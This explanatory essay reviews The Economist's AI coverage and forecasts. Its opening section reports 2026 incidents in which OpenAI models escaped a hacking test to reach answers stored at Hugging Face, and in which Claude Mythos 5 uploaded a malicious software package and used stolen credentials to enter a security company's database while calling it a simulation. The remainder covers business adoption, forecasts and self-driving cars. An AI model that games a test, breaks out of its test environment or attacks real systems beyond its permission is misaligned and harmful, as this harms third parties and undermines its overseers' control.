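On July 21st 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. Newport explains in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the models were trying to do well on the test and that Hugging Face stored the answers. The Economist's 2016 article had reported that the fear owed more to science fiction than to science, but the magazine wrote that this news "sounds like something out of a sci-fi film" (quoted in The Week's *Rogue AI*). The models kept running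 on OpenAI's own computers, however, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes, and did not copy themselves, so the company could still have switched them off.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Each happened during a test in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

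Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to sign up for an email address, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it used a free email service, opened an account on a public library of Python software and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database.

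In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation, and in July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 episode from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had changed its view, concluding that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had pursued its task recklessly.

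This resembles part of Bostrom's argument, since the model did harm while pursuing a narrow goal and nothing suggests malice. It does not support the more frightening parts. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, and another of its models stopped when it realised its target was real. People had also told the models to hack something and had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

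The incidents weaken Ng's claim that there was no realistic path to danger. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

That September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Governments were already arguing about AI. Kahn (2026) reported that a clash over regulation was likely at a G20 meeting and that China had set out demands on AI before a summit with America.

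The attention does not prove that the danger is large, and the companies have interests of their own. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's warning seriously but did not want it used to justify entrenching American labs. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, ranked present harms such as AI in warfare above doom, much as The Economist had. But The Economist could cite technologists who dismissed the danger in 2016, while Lennard has to argue that technologists' warnings about it are a distraction.

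### The Economist's later position

The Economist had never quite told its readers to ignore the risk. In May 2015 a leader said it was prudent to plan for human-level AI, even if it was distant. It added that planning was easier than it seemed, because people already lived with powerful "autonomous entities" such as bureaucracies, markets and armies. Chace, who writes about AI, called the comparison outlandish. It is loose, since all three are made of people and move at human speed.

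The paper remained doubtful for years. Its 2020 Technology Quarterly said existential worries seemed overblown. In April 2023 it published an essay by Ludwig Siegele, who found it hard to imagine language models underpinning "the power to control civilisation", as Wladawsky-Berger quotes him. The leader in that issue called on governments to regulate immediate problems such as intellectual property and to set up bodies to study AI safety. It said stricter rules, like those for nuclear weapons, might be necessary if the dangers grew.

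By April 2026 The Economist was more worried. Anthropic had just unveiled the first Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, and a leader called this "a wake-up call for AI safety". *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026) argued that no country could secure AI safety alone and that co-operation should start with China. After the summer's break-ins, *Who let the bots out?* said developers should be accountable for what their models do. In September The Economist's podcast *The end of the world is AI?* discussed whether pausing development was feasible. The title of an accompanying article suggested that AI could be made safer, but that it might be impossible to get agreement to do so.

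## What did the 2018 and 2020 reports predict for business, and what happened?

The 2018 report was right about where companies would use AI, but several of the forecasts it quoted came true late or not at all. The 2020 report underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, but was more accurate about how slowly companies would change.

### Cheap prediction

The Economist's *GrAIt expectations* (2018), by Alexandra Suich Bass, took its main idea from Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Electricity helped make light about 400 times cheaper than it was in 1800, and Agrawal expected AI to do the same for prediction. Prediction here means using data to estimate anything unknown, such as which customers will pay late or when a jet engine will fail. If such estimates cost almost nothing, a firm can make thousands of them where it used to rely on instinct.

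One of her examples is Leroy Merlin, a French home-improvement chain. Its managers ordered stock on Fridays, and often repeated the previous week's order so they could start the weekend. The firm then began using an algorithm that forecasts demand from past sales and other information, such as the weather. With better forecasts, a shop needs less spare stock to avoid running out. Inventory fell by 8% while sales rose by 2%, so each euro of stock supported about 11% more sales (1.02 / 0.92 = 1.11).

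Those figures came from Vekia, the startup that built the system, and Suich Bass gives no comparison with shops that kept the old method. Much of her evidence has this weakness. Another startup, Digital Genius, told her that its software for drafting customer-service replies had let the airline KLM handle twice as many messages with only 6% more agents. That is 89% more messages per agent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a later academic study in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with AI help. The two workplaces differed, but 14% is probably a better guide to what a typical firm can expect.

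AI is also well suited to planning delivery routes. A van with 25 parcels can make its stops in about 15 septillion (15 followed by 24 zeros) different orders. No computer can check them all, so software has to find a good route another way. The delivery firm UPS told Suich Bass that cutting one mile from each American driver's daily route saved it $50m a year.

Hilton cut its average time to fill a job from 42 days to five using HireVue software that scored applicants' words, intonation and gestures on video. Suich Bass thought algorithms could make hiring fairer, but warned that they might also reinforce discrimination. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

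### The dated forecasts

One of the easiest forecasts to check came from the research firm Gartner, which expected AI to handle 15% of the world's customer-service interactions without human help by 2021, five times the share in 2017. In 2022 Gartner estimated that AI was automating about 1.6% of contact-centre agents' interactions. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the forecast was clearly much too high.

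Gartner also expected the number of phone-based agents worldwide to fall by 10% by 2019. The number of customer-service representatives in America rose slightly over those two years. A fall of roughly 10% came only after January 2023, when companies had begun to use large language models.

Goldman Sachs expected AI to cut logistics costs by at least 5%, which could add $25bn to profits over ten years. American companies' logistics costs instead rose from about 8% of GDP in 2018 to nearly 9% in 2024. The forecast could still have been right, because the pandemic, wages and fuel prices also affected costs, and AI may have kept costs from rising further. Testing it would require an estimate of what logistics would have cost without AI.

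Suich Bass's own remark about jobs has held up better. She wrote that some companies might use AI to avoid creating new jobs rather than to eliminate existing ones. This fits the American payroll data, in which employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

### Surveillance, vendors and the flywheel

The report's closing article, "Two-faced", raises questions about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and competition. The privacy concern comes from a chapter on the workplace, in which Suich Bass described the Silicon Valley office of Humanyze, a firm whose staff wore badges with a microphone, location sensors and a motion detector. Clients saw only figures for whole teams. Amazon had just patented a wristband that could track warehouse workers' hands. She predicted that monitoring would spread and that some of it would cause outrage, and she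 called for new rules. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

Her main concern about competition was what she called a "flywheel". A company that adopts AI early becomes more efficient and can offer lower prices and better service. This attracts customers, whose data improves the AI further. The Chinese insurer Ping An, for example, let customers claim for car damage by sending photos, which could also help train its system. Heath Terry of Goldman Sachs told her that an oil company that used AI to pump 3% more efficiently could cut its prices by 3%, which might force a rival to close.

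Terry's example works only if the rival cannot buy the same software. But another chapter of the report describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft selling ready-made AI to anyone, and it advises large companies to buy most of the AI they need. Large language models have weakened the flywheel further because they learn mostly from public text, so a small firm can do many tasks with a rented model and little data of its own.

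Large firms do use AI more. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, compared with 17% to 20% of all firms. But Allen (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that one can't tell from such figures who gains most. A large firm is more likely to answer yes because it has more people and tasks, and AI may matter more to a small firm. Young firms, which are often small, are also active users. There is still little evidence that AI is creating monopolies outside the technology industry.

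Firms that adopted AI early have not clearly pulled ahead, although "Two-faced" warned that bosses who did not invest early would flounder. By late 2025, Goldman Sachs's index of companies whose earnings could gain most from adopting AI was trailing the stockmarket, according to The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*.

Suich Bass expected the technology giants to have an "unassailable" advantage over startups in selling AI. The giants have done very well. Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue had grown by 82% in a year, amid strong demand for AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not giants in 2018, also became leading sellers of AI to companies, although they rent much of their computing power from the giants. Suich Bass was right to doubt IBM's heavily advertised Watson, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

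### What AI could not do in 2020

By June 2020 enthusiasm was stalling, and Cross set out to explain why in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*. A venture-capital fund had surveyed European AI startups and found that 40% did not seem to use any AI.

Cross described some of the limits as practical. The data a company needs may not exist, or may contain hidden biases. Preparing data can take up to 80% of the time in an AI project, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the issue. Computing for leading systems was also becoming expensive, and the amount they used had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Large organisations are slow to absorb any new technology, as they were with electricity. Cross thought these problems would delay the use of AI without necessarily reducing its potential.

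Cross thought the limits of the algorithms were more serious. Machine learning finds statistical links between the inputs and outputs in its training examples, so it does well on cases like those examples but can fail badly on "edge cases", unusual situations that the examples rarely include. He wrote that such systems struggled to reason, generalise and use common sense, and called the result an "artificial idiot savant". Suich Bass had quoted a Microsoft executive using almost the same phrase, and had described human-like general intelligence as a "distant aspiration".

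The issue's timing was unlucky. It went online on June 11th 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (cristobalrn, 2020). OpenAI had published its paper on the language model GPT-3 on May 28th, and it began offering outside developers access to the model on the day Cross's article appeared. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. This was a kind of generalising, which Cross had listed as a weakness. GPT-3 still made many mistakes in reasoning and common sense, so a sceptic in June 2020 could reasonably have been unimpressed.

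The sceptics' case did not last. Baily and colleagues describe how, by 2025, generative models could do competition-level mathematics and researchers had to keep devising harder tests. Models have since improved well beyond that, and GPT-5.4 usually matched or beat professionals on the work tasks described earlier.

Cross had hedged by writing that the limits would hold "without another breakthrough", and whether one happened depends on what counts as a breakthrough. GPT-3 used a design from 2017 and was largely an existing method on a much bigger scale, so many of the ingredients were available when he wrote. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems step by step, which is easier to call a breakthrough. But Cross had treated the statistical approach itself as the obstacle, and today's chatbots still rely on it.

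He made the same argument about chatbots, which he thought produced "a shallow appearance of understanding, without the reality". That is still open to debate. He also claimed that this would limit how useful chatbots could become, which is easier to test and so far looks wrong. In one experiment programmers finished a task almost 56% faster with an AI assistant, and by late 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. Google's chatbot alone had more than 750m monthly users, according to the company's *Q4 earnings call*.

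### Self-driving cars

Cross wrote that self-driving cars were already delayed and "may never arrive at all". Four months later Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. By September 2026 the service was available in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used the regulator's data to show that Waymo gave 1.53m rides in California that month, a record for the state.

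Cross was right, however, that edge cases make driving hard. They have caused several of Waymo's worst problems. In May 2026 the company recalled about 3,800 cars because of a defect that had sent some of them onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. That month it also stopped freeway rides after cars drove into construction zones. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that a car might not recognise the zone, or might prioritise avoiding another hazard.

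Freeway rides resumed in late July, but the problem came back. On November 5th three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11th, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on other streets.

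The cars also still need human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted them about four times per 100 rides in California between July and September. The company reported 201 collisions there in those months, or six per million miles, including even the slightest contact. Waymo says its cars have 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers on the routes it serves.

### How many companies use AI?

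Cross's judgement that companies would be slow to adopt AI has held up better than his judgements about the technology. In 2023 The Economist cited an official estimate that just 1.6% of American firms had used machine learning in 2020. Current estimates are far higher, but they vary enormously. Allen compares three surveys from the end of 2025:

| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
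| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

All three figures could be accurate. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with ten workers each and one with 910. If only the big firm has adopted AI, and 400 of its workers use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 40% of workers use it themselves. The American economy is nearly as lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

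The measured share of firms using AI also depends on the survey's wording. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", which leaves out much marketing and office work. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from the new wording rather than a sudden rise in adoption.

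In November 2025 the old question misled The Economist, which used it to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%, and concluded that adoption was stalling. The Economist acknowledged that the question might be too narrow and cited other surveys that also showed a slowdown. But the worker survey in Allen's comparison recorded its fastest growth in work-related use that autumn. In a regional survey by the New York Fed (2026), 61% of service firms said they used AI, up from 40% a year earlier and 25% in 2024.

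Adoption is often shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Allen reports that only 12% of workers used generative AI every day in late 2025. Individual workers have taken up AI quickly, but reorganising a company around it takes much longer, roughly as Cross expected.

### The second China and the AI winter

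In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC predicted that AI would add $16trn to the world economy by 2030, more than China's output in 2018. Cross called this implausible. The forecast meant that world output could be up to 14% higher in 2030 than without AI, which requires about 1% of extra growth a year over 13 years. If AI has raised world output by 1% by the end of 2026, which is only a guess, it would have to add roughly 3% a year from then on to meet the forecast, about doubling the world's usual growth rate.

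So Cross will probably be right, though the effects on productivity may arrive late. In 2025 more than 80% of companies using generative AI told the consultancy McKinsey that they saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits. Erik Brynjolfsson describes a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers productivity while firms rebuild their systems, then raises it. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity eventually, but note that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

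Cross's last forecast was about AI winters, periods when disappointment cuts the field's funding and reputation. The issue's closing article recalled the perceptron, an early learning machine that the American navy funded, hoping for a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious. According to Portilla (2020), in *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations*, research on neural networks shrank for a decade after a 1969 book showed that the perceptron could not do some elementary tasks. Cross thought another full winter was unlikely because so many people already used AI. He expected a milder "autumn", like the slump in information technology after the dotcom crash, with voters and courts also restricting AI. A Dutch court had already stopped a government system for detecting welfare fraud.

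The slowdown was short, and investment then rose sharply. In a survey of companies for 2020, 26% of respondents had AI products that earned revenue, about the same as the year before, according to Fortune's *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (2021). Private investors put about $40bn into AI worldwide in 2018, while Google's parent company alone planned to spend between $175bn and $185bn on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. A bust is still possible. In late 2025 The Economist reported an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that technology companies would need about $650bn a year in AI revenue to justify their spending up to 2030, compared with the roughly $50bn they were earning at the time.
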